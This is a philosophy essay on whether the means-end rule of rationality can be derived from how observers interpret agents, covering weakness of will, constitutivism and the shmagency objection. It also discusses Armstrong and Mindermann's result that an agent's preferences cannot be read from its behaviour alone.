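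The defender replies that the derivation assumes only a regularity and concludes with a claim about reasons. This reply can draw on Timothy Schroeder's distinction between a scheme for sorting things and whatever gives the sorting its force. In one of his illustrations, which Beesley repeats, we can check whether the first sentence of Quine's *Word and Object* is consistent with the last sentence of Lewis's *On the Plurality of Worlds*, although nobody is obliged to make them consistent. In another, also repeated by Beesley, we can check whether one person's actions fit another person's beliefs and desires, although neither has done anything wrong if they don't. Beesley takes Davidson to need consistency and coherence only as patterns of this kind. Davidson described his theory as built on norms of rationality, but he added that the formal parts of decision theory, which contain these norms,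 are as precise as any theory in physics.

The reply succeeds against Hoffmann's argument. A descriptive pattern can have exceptions. If Mara catches the train on 249 mornings and stays on the sofa on one, both the pattern and the exception are clear. Fit can also be better or worse without a norm, as when a key fits a lock badly. So the neighbour can interpret Mara without first assuming that she ought to take the means to her ends, or even that she has reason to.

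But departing from a pattern isn't in itself a mistake, any more than a frost in July is. If step 2 supplies only a pattern, anything normative in step 3 must come from the first premise. The argument isn't circular, but it will convince only someone who already accepts that what makes an action interpretable is what counts in favour of it.

### Coherence without an observer

Michael Smith reaches the rule without mentioning interpretation. Smith and Harcourt (2004), in *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality*, disagree about whether his route works. Smith takes the rule to require coherence between what an agent wants for its own sake and her beliefs about what leads to what, and he thinks it a mistake to treat the rule as a condition on choices or intentions. Many of those beliefs aren't about anything she can do. Suppose Mara wants the trains to run and believes that they will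 run only if the drivers end their strike. On Smith's view, coherence requires her to want the strike to end, even though she can do nothing about it. The derivation from interpretability doesn't have this result, because there is no action for the neighbour to make sense of.

Smith adds that agents can satisfy the requirement locally, between one desire and one belief, or more globally. It may also be only one of several requirements on an agent's desires and beliefs. Raz doubts that it is a distinct requirement. To Raz, a teacher who cares about his students but doesn't write the comments he believes are essential to teaching them well seems to fall short by the same standard as anyone else who doesn't act on what they care about. Smith answers that using means takes a special ability, the ability to multiply the strength of a desire by one's confidence that the means will work. The neighbour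 made this calculation on Mara's behalf when weighing the train against an hour's sleep.

The great advantage of this route is that it doesn't need stable desires. If at 6:55 Mara wants to be at work, believes that catching the train is necessary, and has no desire to catch it, her attitudes conflict at that moment, whatever she wanted on Friday. But Smith begins with a requirement of coherence, so his argument doesn't explain where such requirements come from, which is what a naturalist hoped to learn. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) looks to the metaphysics of agency to explain how we can criticise what people want for its own sake, and rejects the answer he gave in *The Moral Problem*. This brings him closer to the philosophers who trace the force of reasons to what it takes to be an agent.

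Harcourt denies that there is any clash when someone wants one thing, believes that another is necessary for it, and doesn't want the second. On this view, the combination looks incoherent only if we falsely assume that we desire every property we know the objects of our desires to have. For example, Mara wants to be at work by nine and knows that she will have to stand for the whole journey, but she need not want to stand. Harcourt also argues that failing to desire the means is sometimes not irrational when people know that they can't get what they want. A man of seventy may long to win the Olympic marathon and know that nobody wins it without years of training, yet have no desire to train.

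Harcourt's point about standing doesn't affect the derivation, which concerns reasons to *take* the means. Mara can have a reason to stand on the train without wanting to. The runner would be a counterexample to step 4 as first stated, because training is necessary for winning and he may want nothing more than to win. The corrected condition avoids this counterexample, since he knows that training would leave his chance of winning at zero.

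Harcourt's diagnosis of where Smith goes wrong is harder to answer. He thinks Smith uses a theory of how desires and beliefs *explain* actions as a theory of rationality. Harcourt accepts the theory as an explanation, but denies that norms about means and ends therefore apply to desires simply as desires. The derivation's first premise relies on the same step from explanation to rationality. Someone who agrees with Harcourt can accept that Mara's desire and belief explain all her walks to the station, but deny that they put her under any rule on the morning she stays at home.

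## Telling a broken rule from a misread desire

Mara broke the means-end rule that morning only if she still wanted to be at work while she sat on the sofa. The neighbour has worked out what she wants from what she does, and that morning she did nothing to get there. So the neighbour could just as well conclude that she didn't want to go.

Korsgaard made this into an objection to Hume in 1997, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*. On her reading, Hume identifies a person's end with what the person wants most, and infers this from what the person does. She says that if we identify a person's end this way, it is "impossible to find a case in which he violates the instrumental principle".

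Suppose we tell a man with a bad tooth that he ought to see a dentist. Korsgaard (1999) argues in *The Myth of Egoism* that if people always take the means once they see that it will get them what they want, we are only predicting that he would go if he understood his situation. We use "ought" the same way when we say someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. If he isn't home, our prediction was wrong, but he hasn't broken any rule. Even if we could reliably predict that people cry and stamp their feet when criticised, nobody would think reason required it of them.

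The man who drinks petrol because he believes it is gin is acting sensibly given that belief, so ordinary mistakes like his don't provide the missing violations. Korsgaard's example of a real violation is Howard, who is in his thirties and will die before he is fifty unless he has a course of injections. He has a horror of injections and refuses them, though he agrees that a long life is the greater good. Korsgaard stipulates that Howard doesn't secretly want to die young, but the neighbour has to find evidence of what Mara wants.

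### Nine trains in ten days

Korsgaard's objection works against an interpreter who reads each action separately, but one who assumes that the agent's desires are stable can find a day when the agent's actions conflict with the rest of the record.

Suppose Mara catches the 7:10 on nine working days and stays on the sofa on the tenth. On one description, she wants to be at work on time throughout and lapses one day in ten. On another, she picks between the train and the sofa at random. These descriptions give her ten days the probabilities

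$$0.9^9\times 0.1\approx 0.039 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5^{10}\approx 0.001.$$

The record is about forty times more probable if she has the desire. A neighbour who first thought the two descriptions equally likely should now be about 97.5 per cent confident that she has it. Since the attributed desire covers all ten days, the tenth day counts as a lapse.

A rival description is that Mara's desire vanished on day ten. She then did what she wanted every day, so the record has probability 1. But the neighbour picked day ten after seeing what happened. If the desire may be present or absent on any day, this kind of theory can fit all $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible records. Unless it makes some records more likely in advance, it gives each one a probability of 1/1,024, which is no better than random choice.

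The lapse theory has to pay for its freedom too, because the neighbour also took the figure of one day in ten from the record. If every lapse rate $r$ from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the record's probability is

$$\int_0^1 r(1-r)^9\,dr=\frac{1}{110}\approx 0.009,$$

which is still about nine times better than random choice.

A more modest rival is harder to beat. Suppose Mara's desire goes missing for a day at a time, about one day in ten. The probability of her record is then $0.9^9\times0.1$ again, exactly as on the lapse theory. The two theories agree about every possible sequence of trains and sofas, so watching more mornings can't separate them. (If the desire had gone for good, the following mornings would show it.)

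The neighbour can do better by looking at what else Mara does on the tenth morning. If she still wants to be at work, she may swear at the clock or ring round for a lift. Suppose she would look for a lift eight times in ten if she still had the desire, and one time in ten if she didn't. Seeing her ring round would then favour the lapse theory by eight to one. Someone could reply that the desire disappeared at ten to seven and came back at quarter past, but that extra freedom would count against their theory as well.

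Even so, Mara can miss her train without breaking the rule. Her alarm may have failed, or she may have thought it was Saturday. Or she may have valued the extra sleep more than catching the train that day, in which case the derivation doesn't apply. To break the rule in the way the derivation covers, she must want one thing more than another, know how to get it, and still do the other. Philosophers disagree about how that is possible.

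### Weakness of will

Davidson called such behaviour incontinence, an old word for weakness of will. Someone acts incontinently if she does one thing intentionally while believing that she could do another, and judging that the other would be better, all things considered. He found three claims about it hard to deny:

- If someone wants to do x more than y, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do x if she does either intentionally.
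- If she judges that x would be better than y, she wants to do x more.
- People sometimes act incontinently.

The first two seem to rule out the third. Davidson's solution distinguishes a judgement that an action is best *given* certain reasons from an outright judgement in its favour, which he identified with intending to do it. *Davidson on Weakness of Will (Part 3)* (2008), a philosophy blog post, gives the example of Mr Smith, who is considering a third glass of wine. Given one of his reasons, having the glass is better, but given all of them, stopping is better. If he still judges outright in favour of the wine, he wants it more and drinks it. All three claims are then true, provided the second is about outright judgements.

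Mr Smith drinks for a reason, so an observer can make sense of what he does. But he violates the principle of continence, which requires him to do what he judges best given all the relevant reasons he has. Beesley applies the principle to intentions rather than actions, because a man who resolves to have a drink against his better judgement has already violated it, even if the bottle turns out to be empty.

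This shows that incontinence is logically possible, but not how it happens. Davidson suggested that the mind has partly independent compartments. In Beesley's example, a desire for pleasant tastes and a belief about cake belong to one compartment, and worries about health and appearance belong to others. He judges that, all things considered, he shouldn't have the cake, but the desire and belief in the first compartment cause him to eat it anyway. They give him a reason to eat the cake, but not a reason to ignore his own judgement. In another explanation, which Beesley takes from Zheng, desires rise sharply when a reward is close, while a person's considered judgement reflects what she wants on average over a longer period. Beesley thinks each explanation may be right in some cases.

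On either explanation, the neighbour can attribute a lapse only against a background of normal conduct. If Beesley kicked a queue-jumper in the shin, we could say that a vengeful desire had overcome his judgement, because he usually acts as he judges best. We would not have to conclude that he approves of kicking people. But even a lapse must meet Beesley's minimum for interpretable action, which is that the agent expects it to serve some desire at least a little.

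Davidson's account therefore allows people to violate a principle, but that principle isn't quite the means-end rule. A case that Beesley takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele illustrates the difference. John needs to find out his blood type for a biology assignment. He intends to prick his finger, but he can't do it when the needle gets close. Mele describes this as weakness against an intention. Beesley says that either fear stopped John, so that he didn't act at all, or he changed his mind.

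That looks like the move Korsgaard complained about, with intentions in place of desires. But John can still break the means-end rule. He does so if he gives up the intention to prick his finger but keeps the intention to finish the assignment, knowing that he can't finish it any other way.

### How a weaker desire can win

A simpler explanation of weakness of will is that a desire can move someone more strongly than its importance to her warrants. Beesley considers John Heil's version of this and is sceptical, because he thinks that how desirable something seems to us is the same thing as how strongly we desire it. He would want to know why the two should ever differ.

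Followers of Hume often hold both that agents do whatever they expect to satisfy their desires most and that it is rational to do so. If "desires" means the same in both views, nobody can act irrationally. In *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, Sinhababu (2011) keeps both views but measures desires differently in each. What an agent does depends on the force of her desires when she acts, but what it is rational for her to do depends on their lasting strength.

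The two differ because seeing or imagining something vividly increases the force of a desire for it. Howard can picture the needle much more easily than he can picture being a happy man of sixty. On the earlier figures, Mara's desire to catch the train has a lasting strength of 9, and her desire for another hour's sleep has a lasting strength of 4. Now suppose that the warmth of the bed triples the force of her desire for sleep. At 6:55 that desire has a force of 12, against 9 for the train, so she stays in bed, although it would be rational for her to get up.

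We already describe people in this way. Sinhababu gives the example of a man trying to quit smoking. While he is asleep, we can truly say that he wants to quit more than he wants to smoke, even if we know that he would light up in a smoky bar. He knows it too, and keeps away from such places. If Mara puts her alarm clock on the far side of the room, the neighbour has similar evidence about her. It is stronger evidence of what she wants in the evening than of what she wants in the morning, because someone who expected her desire to disappear overnight might take the same precaution.

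Korsgaard anticipated this kind of reply. She objects that if we say a person ought to pursue what she "really" wants rather than what she is about to pursue, we give those real desires an authority that the means-end rule doesn't supply. Sinhababu answers that the Humean view of rationality can refer to lasting desires. He admits that he must then give up a traditional argument for the view, which relies on the premise that an action can't be rational for someone unless she is most motivated to do it. He argues instead from how well the view fits our judgements about examples. For example, a smoker is more strongly moved to smoke in a bar than while jogging, but he seems to have no more reason to smoke there.

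That support is weak for a philosopher who wants to derive the rule, since judgements about what is rational are part of what the derivation should explain. Interpretability can provide a separate reason to prefer lasting strengths, because only they make sense of Mara's conduct on many occasions. This explains why the neighbour would use them, but it doesn't yet explain why Mara should be guided by them at 6:55.

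### Asking Mara about it

Another account of lapses concerns what happens when an agent notices her own attitudes. In *What is (In)coherence?*, Worsnip argues that attitudes are jointly incoherent if anyone who has them is disposed to give up at least one of them under full transparency, which means that she knows, explicitly and consciously, that she has them all and isn't deceiving herself. Worsnip adds that this disposition is part of what it is to have at least some of those attitudes.

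Suppose that at 6:55 Mara intends to be at work by nine, believes that she must now intend to catch the 7:10, and doesn't intend to catch it. She can stay in this state for a while if she avoids thinking about it. If her flatmate then points out all three facts, on Worsnip's account she will tend to change something. She may jump up to catch it, or she may say that she isn't going in after all. So people can break the rule, even though having an intention involves a tendency to comply with it.

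This also suggests a way to tell a lapse from a missing desire. If Mara had stopped wanting to be at work, the flatmate's remark would give her nothing to revise, and she would probably say that she was staying at home. The test is imperfect, because someone who has quietly given up a plan may take it up again when asked about it.

A person who sees the conflict clearly and still does nothing is harder to classify. Howard knows he won't live past fifty without the injections, yet he refuses them. Perhaps he never intended to live past fifty and only thinks it would be good, in which case he may not be incoherent in this way. Or perhaps he does intend it, and his horror of needles keeps his disposition to take the means to his ends from having its usual effect. If we explain every such case the first way, we face Korsgaard's objection again, but if we always choose the second, we can keep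 attributing an end to someone however little he does about it.

Fink (2022), in *What (in)coherence is not*, objects that Worsnip's account can't assess every combination of attitudes, and that it counts an agent as incoherent merely for having one particular attitude. These objections are serious for a general definition, but less serious for the narrower claim that people who notice a conflict between their ends and means tend to resolve it. The neighbour needs only the narrower claim here.

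### What conduct alone can't settle

So far the neighbour has assumed that Mara is reasonably good at getting what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much depends on an assumption like this. The paper is about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but its argument applies to any observer.

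They describe a person by two things. A *reward function* $R$ says how much she values each action in each situation, and a *planner* $p$ turns those values into conduct. The planner includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. If $\pi$ is her complete pattern of behaviour, a planner and a reward function are compatible with it when

$$p(R)=\pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly, including what the agent would do in every situation. They prove that for any pattern of behaviour and *any* reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is.

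A case with only two actions shows the problem. Suppose Mara values the train at 1 and the sofa at −1, or the other way round. A perfect planner always takes the higher-valued action, while a reverse planner always takes the lower-valued one.

| Planner | Value of the train | Value of the sofa | What Mara does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | −1 | Takes the train |
| Perfect | −1 | 1 | Stays on the sofa |
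| Reverse | 1 | −1 | Stays on the sofa |
| Reverse | −1 | 1 | Takes the train |

If a woman takes the train to work, she may want to go to work and plan perfectly, or she may want to stay at home and do the opposite of what she wants. Watching her on unusual days doesn't help, because both descriptions predict the same behavior on those days too. Asking her doesn't help either if speaking is another action in which she might do the opposite of what she wants.

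The ten-day calculation has the same weakness. Suppose Mara wants to stay at home but does the reverse on nine days out of ten. Her record again has probability $0.9^9\times0.1$, but now the nine train journeys are the lapses, and she took the means to her end only on the tenth day.

Simplicity doesn't favour the sensible description over the reverse planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Putting one minus sign in front of the values and another in the planner turns the sensible description into its opposite, so the two programs are almost equally long. Some absurd descriptions, such as one on which Mara values nothing and simply produces her behaviour, are about as short as any compatible description can be.

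These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct description of Mara is a single character, so the proofs assume a language that can briefly express operations like reversing a sign. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a description most people would accept is *more* complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to record people's biases in detail. For instance, it would have to include why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

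### The assumptions that interpreters add

Interpreters usually get round this problem by assuming that people are roughly rational. A common version in machine learning is that an agent chooses better options more often, with a probability that grows exponentially with their value. If $u_T$ and $u_S$ are the values of the train and the sofa, then

$$P(\text{train})=\frac{e^{\beta u_T}}{e^{\beta u_T}+e^{\beta u_S}},$$

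where $\beta$ measures how reliably Mara's choices follow her values. If she takes the train nine times in ten, it follows that

$$\beta\,(u_T-u_S)=\ln 9\approx 2.2.$$

Mara's conduct determines only this product. With $\beta=1$ the train is worth 2.2 more to her than the sofa, and with $\beta=-1$ the sofa is worth 2.2 more than the train. The neighbour has to assume that $\beta$ is positive, which amounts to assuming that she tends to take the means to her ends.

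It isn't always enough to assume that errors are random, because people also repeat the same mistake. If Mara stayed on the sofa every Monday through weakness of will, an interpreter who allowed only for random slips would conclude that she wanted to stay home on Mondays. To call those Mondays lapses, the neighbour needs further assumptions, such as that people rarely want to lose their jobs, or that a desire that lasts from Tuesday to Friday probably exists on Monday too. Evidence about how her mind works could also help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns only behaviour. Davidson's compartments and Sinhababu's vivid images are claims about what goes on inside people.

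Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumptions "normative" and compare their result to Hume's point that we can't infer what ought to be from what is. They argue that people must share many such assumptions, because people often agree about who is being irrational. But they also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so two neighbours from different places might not find the same lapses in Mara's year.

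If these assumptions are norms, Hoffmann's charge that interpretation relies on the rule applies again. The earlier reply still works for the assumption that $\beta$ is positive, which only describes what Mara tends to do. That tendency is also part of the definition of a desire, so an interpretivist can reject the reverse planner as a misuse of the word "desire". Interpretation does use the rule here, but as a description of how agents mostly behave.

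This creates a problem for the derivation, because if the neighbour assumes from the start that people mostly take the means to their ends, finding that they do is no evidence for the rule. The definition also excludes only an agent who generally works against her desires, so the neighbour still needs the assumptions about jobs and lasting desires to tell whether Mara's Mondays are lapses or days when she wants something else.

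It also means that Mara can break the rule on some mornings but not on most, because someone who rarely did anything about her supposed ends would not have those ends. This is a real restriction, but Korsgaard's own view has a similar one. She holds that willing an end requires setting oneself to bring it about, and as Finlay notes, Kant and his followers often use "will" to mean actually pursuing something. Korsgaard compares the principles of reason to English grammar, which describes how people construct sentences insofar as they are speaking English. Someone can get a sentence wrong and still be speaking English, as long as her sentences sometimes follow the grammar.

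The remaining part of Korsgaard's objection is that someone can conform to a principle without following it. Someone can believe that it is raining, that if it is raining the match is off, and that the match is off, without connecting these beliefs. The beliefs conform to the rules of logic, but on her view the person has not reasoned from one to another. Similarly, Mara's desire and belief could cause her to catch the train nine days out of ten without her ever treating the fact that it gets her to work as settling what she must do.

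## Judging whether the result is an "ought"

Suppose that on Tuesday the neighbour explains to Mara that, according to the derivation, spending Monday on the sofa didn't fit her desires and beliefs, and that a creature whose conduct never fitted would have no desires or beliefs at all. Mara can agree with all of this and still wonder why she should have got up. She knew what she wanted and which train she needed. She doesn't see what facts about interpretation have to do with what she ought to do.

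### Hampton's challenge

Jean Hampton thought that a naturalist couldn't answer her, because the means-end rule is supposed to have the same authority as the moral demands that many naturalists reject. In a passage that Finlay quotes, she points out that an "ought" may depend on a desire without being a desire. If Mara gets up because she ought to, and not just because she wants to be at work, she is moved by the kind of authority that people claim for morality. A naturalist who finds that authority incredible in morality should find it incredible here too. Beesley opens his first chapter with Hampton's conclusion that naturalism leaves us without "any imperative, even imperatives of instrumental reason".

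Rationalists reverse the argument. Nearly everyone accepts the means-end rule, they say, so nearly everyone already accepts one demand of pure reason and has lost the best reason for rejecting others. Hampton went further and included the choice of ends in the rule. On her view, a rational agent wills the end she judges best, and willing it means staying committed to it through her actions. Finlay objects that this is hardly recognisable as a rule about means, and that no follower of Hume will grant that reason prescribes ends. The first objection seems right, since Mara has failed to take the means to her end even if she could have chosen a better end than punctuality. But Hampton's challenge doesn't depend on her version of the rule.

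### Beesley's constitutive commitment

Beesley tries to meet the challenge by saying what normativity is. He starts from interpretivism, which implies that anything with desires must generally act in ways that fit them. This is necessary for being that kind of creature, and he argues that it is also inescapable. Mara could end her interpretability by choosing to kill herself, but she can't choose to do something uninterpretable, because only an interpretable creature can choose. He calls such an attempt a practical contradiction. In his terms, an agent is committed to constraints that are both necessary and inescapable for it, and he proposes that normativity is nothing more than this commitment. On this view, a lapse is a failing because it conflicts with what the agent is committed to by being an agent.

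The proposal has two attractions. The commitment applies to Mara whatever she wants, as the rule must, even though her particular reasons depend on what she wants. The commitment also leaves room for lapses, since it only requires that her conduct generally fit her attitudes.

One difficulty is that a commitment is normally something like a promise, and a requirement can be necessary and inescapable without being one. A mammal must generally keep its blood warm and can't stop being a mammal, but a mammal with a chill hasn't broken a commitment. Beesley would answer that he means only requirements on attitudes and actions, but that restriction still includes too much. Interpretation also requires that people's movements generally match their intentions, so when the nervous pianist Isabella hits the wrong notes, she violates a constraint on interpretable creatures just as Mara did. Beesley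 calls an action like Isabella's failed rather than irrational. That is surely right, but then something besides the constraint's role in interpretation must make Mara's failure a failure of reason.

The other familiar difficulty is that failing to take the means to one's ends on a single Monday doesn't break a commitment to take them generally, and interpretability doesn't require a commitment to take them every time.

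Beesley himself says the main steps need a defence he doesn't give. These include the priority of interpretation over belief and action, and the reduction of normativity to what a creature's nature commits it to.

### Korsgaard on willing an end

Korsgaard locates the commitment in the act of willing, which seems likely to give a better account of the particular morning. For Korsgaard, to will an end is to give oneself a kind of law that covers later occasions when one will be tempted to do something else. If Mara always let dread or dullness throw her off course, different desires would move her body at different times, and there would be no agent who willed anything. By taking the means to her ends, she makes herself someone who acts. So when she decided on Sunday to be at work by nine, the decision already applied to 6:55 on Monday, and on the sofa she went back on her own decision.

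But Korsgaard allows that people may change their minds, as long as they don't do so all the time. Finlay replies that if Mara would stop being an agent only by never or seldom taking the means, she can reasonably neglect them on many occasions, as people neglect advice to brush their teeth. He also asks why she shouldn't give up being an agent of this kind, since Buddhists and existentialists have recommended abandoning the idea of a self. If the reason is her desire to exist as an agent, the rule depends on a desire after all. If she is rationally required to go on existing as one, that requirement is less obvious than the rule it is supposed to support.

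Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, attacks another part of the account, Korsgaard's claim that choosing involves accepting a principle about what one has reason to do. A teacher attracted by the thought of the beach may skip class without accepting that the pleasure of going is any reason to do so. Korsgaard suggests that the teacher makes an exception for the occasion. But either he thinks the exception is justified, and so isn't acting against his judgement, or he knowingly violates his own principle, and so his choice didn't express it. People can also be very clever about means to ends they think little of. Wallace's example is the talent many of us show for procrastinating. Whatever force the means-end rule has, it must apply to such people too.

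*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, by K. L. Sylvan, counts Wallace among the philosophers who trace the rule to requirements on belief. On such a view, Mara can't intend to be at work by nine without believing that she can get there. If she also believes that she will get there only if she intends to catch the train, and knows that she doesn't intend to catch it, her beliefs conflict. The same applies to the teacher at the beach, because the conflict doesn't depend on his thinking well of his end. A naturalist would then have to explain one kind of "ought" instead of two, but it would still be an "ought", and someone could ask what is wrong with inconsistent beliefs.

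### Agents and shmagents

David Enoch objects to all attempts to base normativity on what it takes to be an agent. Suppose following the means-end rule is part of being an agent. Someone could reply that she is happy to be a "shmagent", something very like an agent but without that commitment. If we tell her that she won't count as acting, she can ask why she should care. The rule binds her only if there is a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, and no account of what agents are can supply one.

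The usual reply is that nobody can opt out of being an agent. A person who demands a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, as agents do. Enoch accepts for the sake of argument that agency is inescapable, but denies that this gives us a reason to pursue its aims. If I couldn't leave a game of chess, it wouldn't follow that I had a reason to checkmate my opponent. I might push the pieces about until the game ended.

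The objection looks weaker when the alternative to being an agent is being uninterpretable. We can imagine a shmagent who has beliefs, plans and preferences and lacks only the unity that Korsgaard thinks agents need. But if interpretivism is true, a creature that nobody could interpret has no beliefs, plans or preferences, so it couldn't prefer its own condition to ours or ask why it should change. This rules out a complete escape from the condition more firmly than Korsgaard can, but it doesn't yet show that a condition we can't avoid has authority over us.

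Beesley concedes that Enoch's objection succeeds against the claim that facts about agency *ground* normativity, because it is unclear how an unavoidable practice could create any significance. But he thinks the objection fails against a reduction. If being normative just is being a constraint of this kind, then why the constraints are normative needs no more explanation than why H₂O is water. We can still ask whether the reduction is a good one.

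That is a fair reply, but a good reduction has to preserve most of what we already believed about the thing reduced. Just as H₂O has to be what fills the lakes, an "ought" has to be something Mara can use in deciding whether to get up. If she stays on the sofa at 6:55, the neighbour will put it down to a warm bed and she will be almost exactly as interpretable as before, so she isn't choosing between the train and uninterpretability. There can therefore be a more modest shmagent, who meets the constraints well enough to have beliefs and desires and sees no reason to meet them any better. Beesley can point out that interpretation becomes less determinate the more someone departs from the constraints, but that makes things harder for the neighbour, and Mara may not mind.

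In *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, Leffler (2019) examines the theories of Korsgaard, Velleman, Paul Katsafanas and Michael Smith, and concludes that the shmagency objection defeats them, partly because it arises in new forms. He thinks a theory of this general type can still work. His own starts from a Humean account of agency and adds a principle of instrumental rationality, on which someone is irrational if she desires something, believes an action is the best means to it, and has no desire to perform that action as a means. He then explains reasons through the desires of idealised agents. The principle concerns desires for means rather than actions, so it doesn't quite cover Mara, who may want to catch the train and still not move.

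Leffler also defines a "partial" view, on which the features of agency that explain norms must be ones it is justifiable to have, not just ones every agent has. This would answer the shmagent, but someone who hopes to derive the first "ought" from facts about interpretation can't start with a justification for being interpretable.

### Dreier's regress

James Dreier's defence of the rule starts from what happens when we try to give somebody a reason to follow it. He uses a story by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise tells Achilles that he accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles adds a further premise, that if the first premises are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise accepts this too but still doesn't accept the conclusion, and Achilles can go on adding premises for ever.

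Suppose that Mara wants to be at work and knows that the train is the only way to get there, but isn't moved to catch it. Giving her the further end of following the rule wouldn't help, just as giving the tortoise a further premise doesn't help. Nor would offering her money or reminding her of a promise, since she would still have to be moved to do what earning the money or keeping the promise required. Dreier concludes that the rule differs from other reasons because without it none of them could affect what a person does. He accepts that the rule therefore holds regardless of desire, and thinks that a sceptic about morality can allow this one exception.

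This does show how the means-end rule differs from a moral demand. A person who ignores morality can still respond to many reasons, while someone who never took the means to anything couldn't respond to any. But in the story Mara lacks the disposition to take the means to her ends, and having that disposition would be enough to stop the regress. Anyone with desires already has it, on the definition of desire used from the beginning. It can also fail occasionally without leaving her unable to respond to reasons, so the regress doesn't explain what was wrong with her failure on one Monday.

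### Hubin's groundless rule

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, thinks that a Humean should stop looking for a foundation. He traces the demand for one to three claims:

- Practical reason endorses only what serves an agent's ends.
- Ends can't pass on reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.
- Nobody's ultimate ends are rational or irrational in themselves.

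Together they imply that practical reason endorses nothing. Hubin gives up the second, and uses a dispute in legal philosophy to show how. Suppose a parking rule is valid because a council passed it properly, and the council's powers come from a statute. This can't go back forever, so the legal system must have a most basic rule. Hans Kelsen thought that this rule had to be valid too, but could say only that we presuppose its validity. H. L. A. Hart replied that it is neither valid nor invalid. People in fact accept it, and to call another law valid is to say that it meets the tests this rule lays down. Hart compared the rule to the standard metre bar in Paris, because it makes no sense to call the bar a correct or incorrect measure of metres.

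In the same way, Mara's ultimate ends are brute facts about her, neither advisable nor inadvisable. For an action to be rationally advisable is simply for it to stand in the right relation to them. Hubin says that people trivially ought, in this sense, to take efficient means to their ends. But he admits that this "ought" is modest, because it evaluates actions from the agent's own point of view and doesn't express anyone's endorsement. He would urge people with National Socialist values to act against the reasons they have in this sense. He also grants that someone can find such evaluations uninteresting and that nobody can refute this lack of interest.

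A naturalist can accept all this, but it fits awkwardly with interpretability. Warren Quinn imagined having an odd state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off. He couldn't see how it would give him even a slight reason to turn one on. Hubin agrees, and replies that a bare disposition isn't a way of valuing anything. A defender of the derivation can't easily give the same reply, because the derivation defines desire only as a disposition to act on one's beliefs. If Quinn's man also looked for radios and crossed rooms to reach them, the neighbour could interpret his whole day by attributing one stable desire. By the derivation's first premise, he would then have a reason to turn on the next radio he saw. The defender can accept that and say that "reason" means no more than this. Or the definition of desire could require the man to see something good in a playing radio, but then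 his reasons would depend on more than what makes his conduct interpretable.

### Finlay's "ought" without a command

Finlay thinks that Hampton asks naturalists to explain something that doesn't exist. Once the rule concerns intentions, he argues, nobody can break it, so there is no point in reason commanding people to follow it. Suppose that you intend to spot the kitten on a dark floor so as not to tread on it, and you believe you must turn on the light. You intend to turn on the light, because you see it as your means of spotting the kitten, but you don't intend to startle the fish, even though you know the light will do so. For Finlay, intending an end already includes intending whatever you believe you must do to reach it. On this view, a smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then lights up has dropped his end or is fooling himself about it.

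Mara's case is harder for Finlay if she has the plan but isn't thinking about it. He grants that people keep intentions when they aren't thinking about them, and that overlooking one may look like a genuine violation. He suggests that she could have had a lapse of memory, or that she doesn't really have the intention at that moment. Either explanation might be true of an absent-minded person, but both are less convincing for someone who remembers the plan and is avoiding thinking about it.

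In his positive view, Finlay keeps the word "ought" but changes its meaning, so that every "ought" is relative to some end. Mara ought to catch the train relative to being at work by nine, and she ought to stay where she is relative to getting some rest. When we tell people what they ought to do if they want something, we are usually telling them about a good means to it. Rationalists ask which desire could require people to take the means to *all* their ends. Finlay answers that no single desire has to, because the desire for each end requires taking the means to that end.

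This suits an interpretivist well, especially its account of the word "irrational". Finlay suggests that people use the word to judge conduct by someone's stable desires rather than fleeting ones. A footballer who fouls in a rage and costs his team the match is irrational because he has wanted to win all along. Stable desires are also the ones an interpreter is best placed to find. So the neighbour can call Mara's conduct on Monday irrational, meaning that she ought to have caught the train, relative to something she has wanted all year. But Finlay adds that such criticism guides people only insofar as those desires move them, and at 6:55 Mara's desire to be at work may hardly move her. His answer to Hampton is that the naturalist can keep every particular "ought" about means and give up the idea that reason commands anyone to comply.

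### Raskolnikov's axe

In Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, Raskolnikov plans to murder an old pawnbroker and escape detection. He has to carry an axe through the streets unseen, so he sews a loop inside his coat to hang it from. Suppose he had believed the loop was necessary and gone on intending the murder, but never got round to sewing it. He would have been incoherent in the same way as Mara. Yet most people will deny that he ought to sew the loop, and many will deny that he has any reason to.

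Both judgements can be true if being coherent is different from having a reason. Raskolnikov violates a coherence requirement, which he can satisfy either by sewing the loop or by giving up the murder, but he has reason only to give up the murder. This is why many philosophers accept the requirement but deny that having an end by itself gives anyone a reason to take the means.

It is difficult to hold this position and also say that people *ought* to be coherent. Raz (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, relies on the principle that people have reason to do whatever would bring them into line with the reasons that apply to them. With $E$ and $M$ as before, but now about Raskolnikov, let $R$ stand for "there is reason for him to make it true that". Then

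$$R(\neg E \lor M)\;\Rightarrow\; R(M)\ \text{ and }\ R(\neg E).$$

If there is reason for Raskolnikov either to give up the murder or to sew the loop, then he has a reason to sew it, because sewing it would be enough. The wide version of the rule was meant to avoid this result. John Broome, the target of the argument, rejects the inference. But Raz also reports that Broome no longer holds that people ought to intend the means, and now speaks of what rationality requires, which need not give anyone a reason.

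The derivation from interpretability is in a worse position than Broome's, because it begins with a claim about reasons and ends with one about coherence. By its first three steps, the loop's usefulness gives Raskolnikov a reason to sew it. The usual defence is that other reasons outweigh this one. That may be true of Raskolnikov, whose conscience torments him, but on this view only his own desires can supply those other reasons. A murderer with less conscience might have no desires that give him a reason not to sew the loop.

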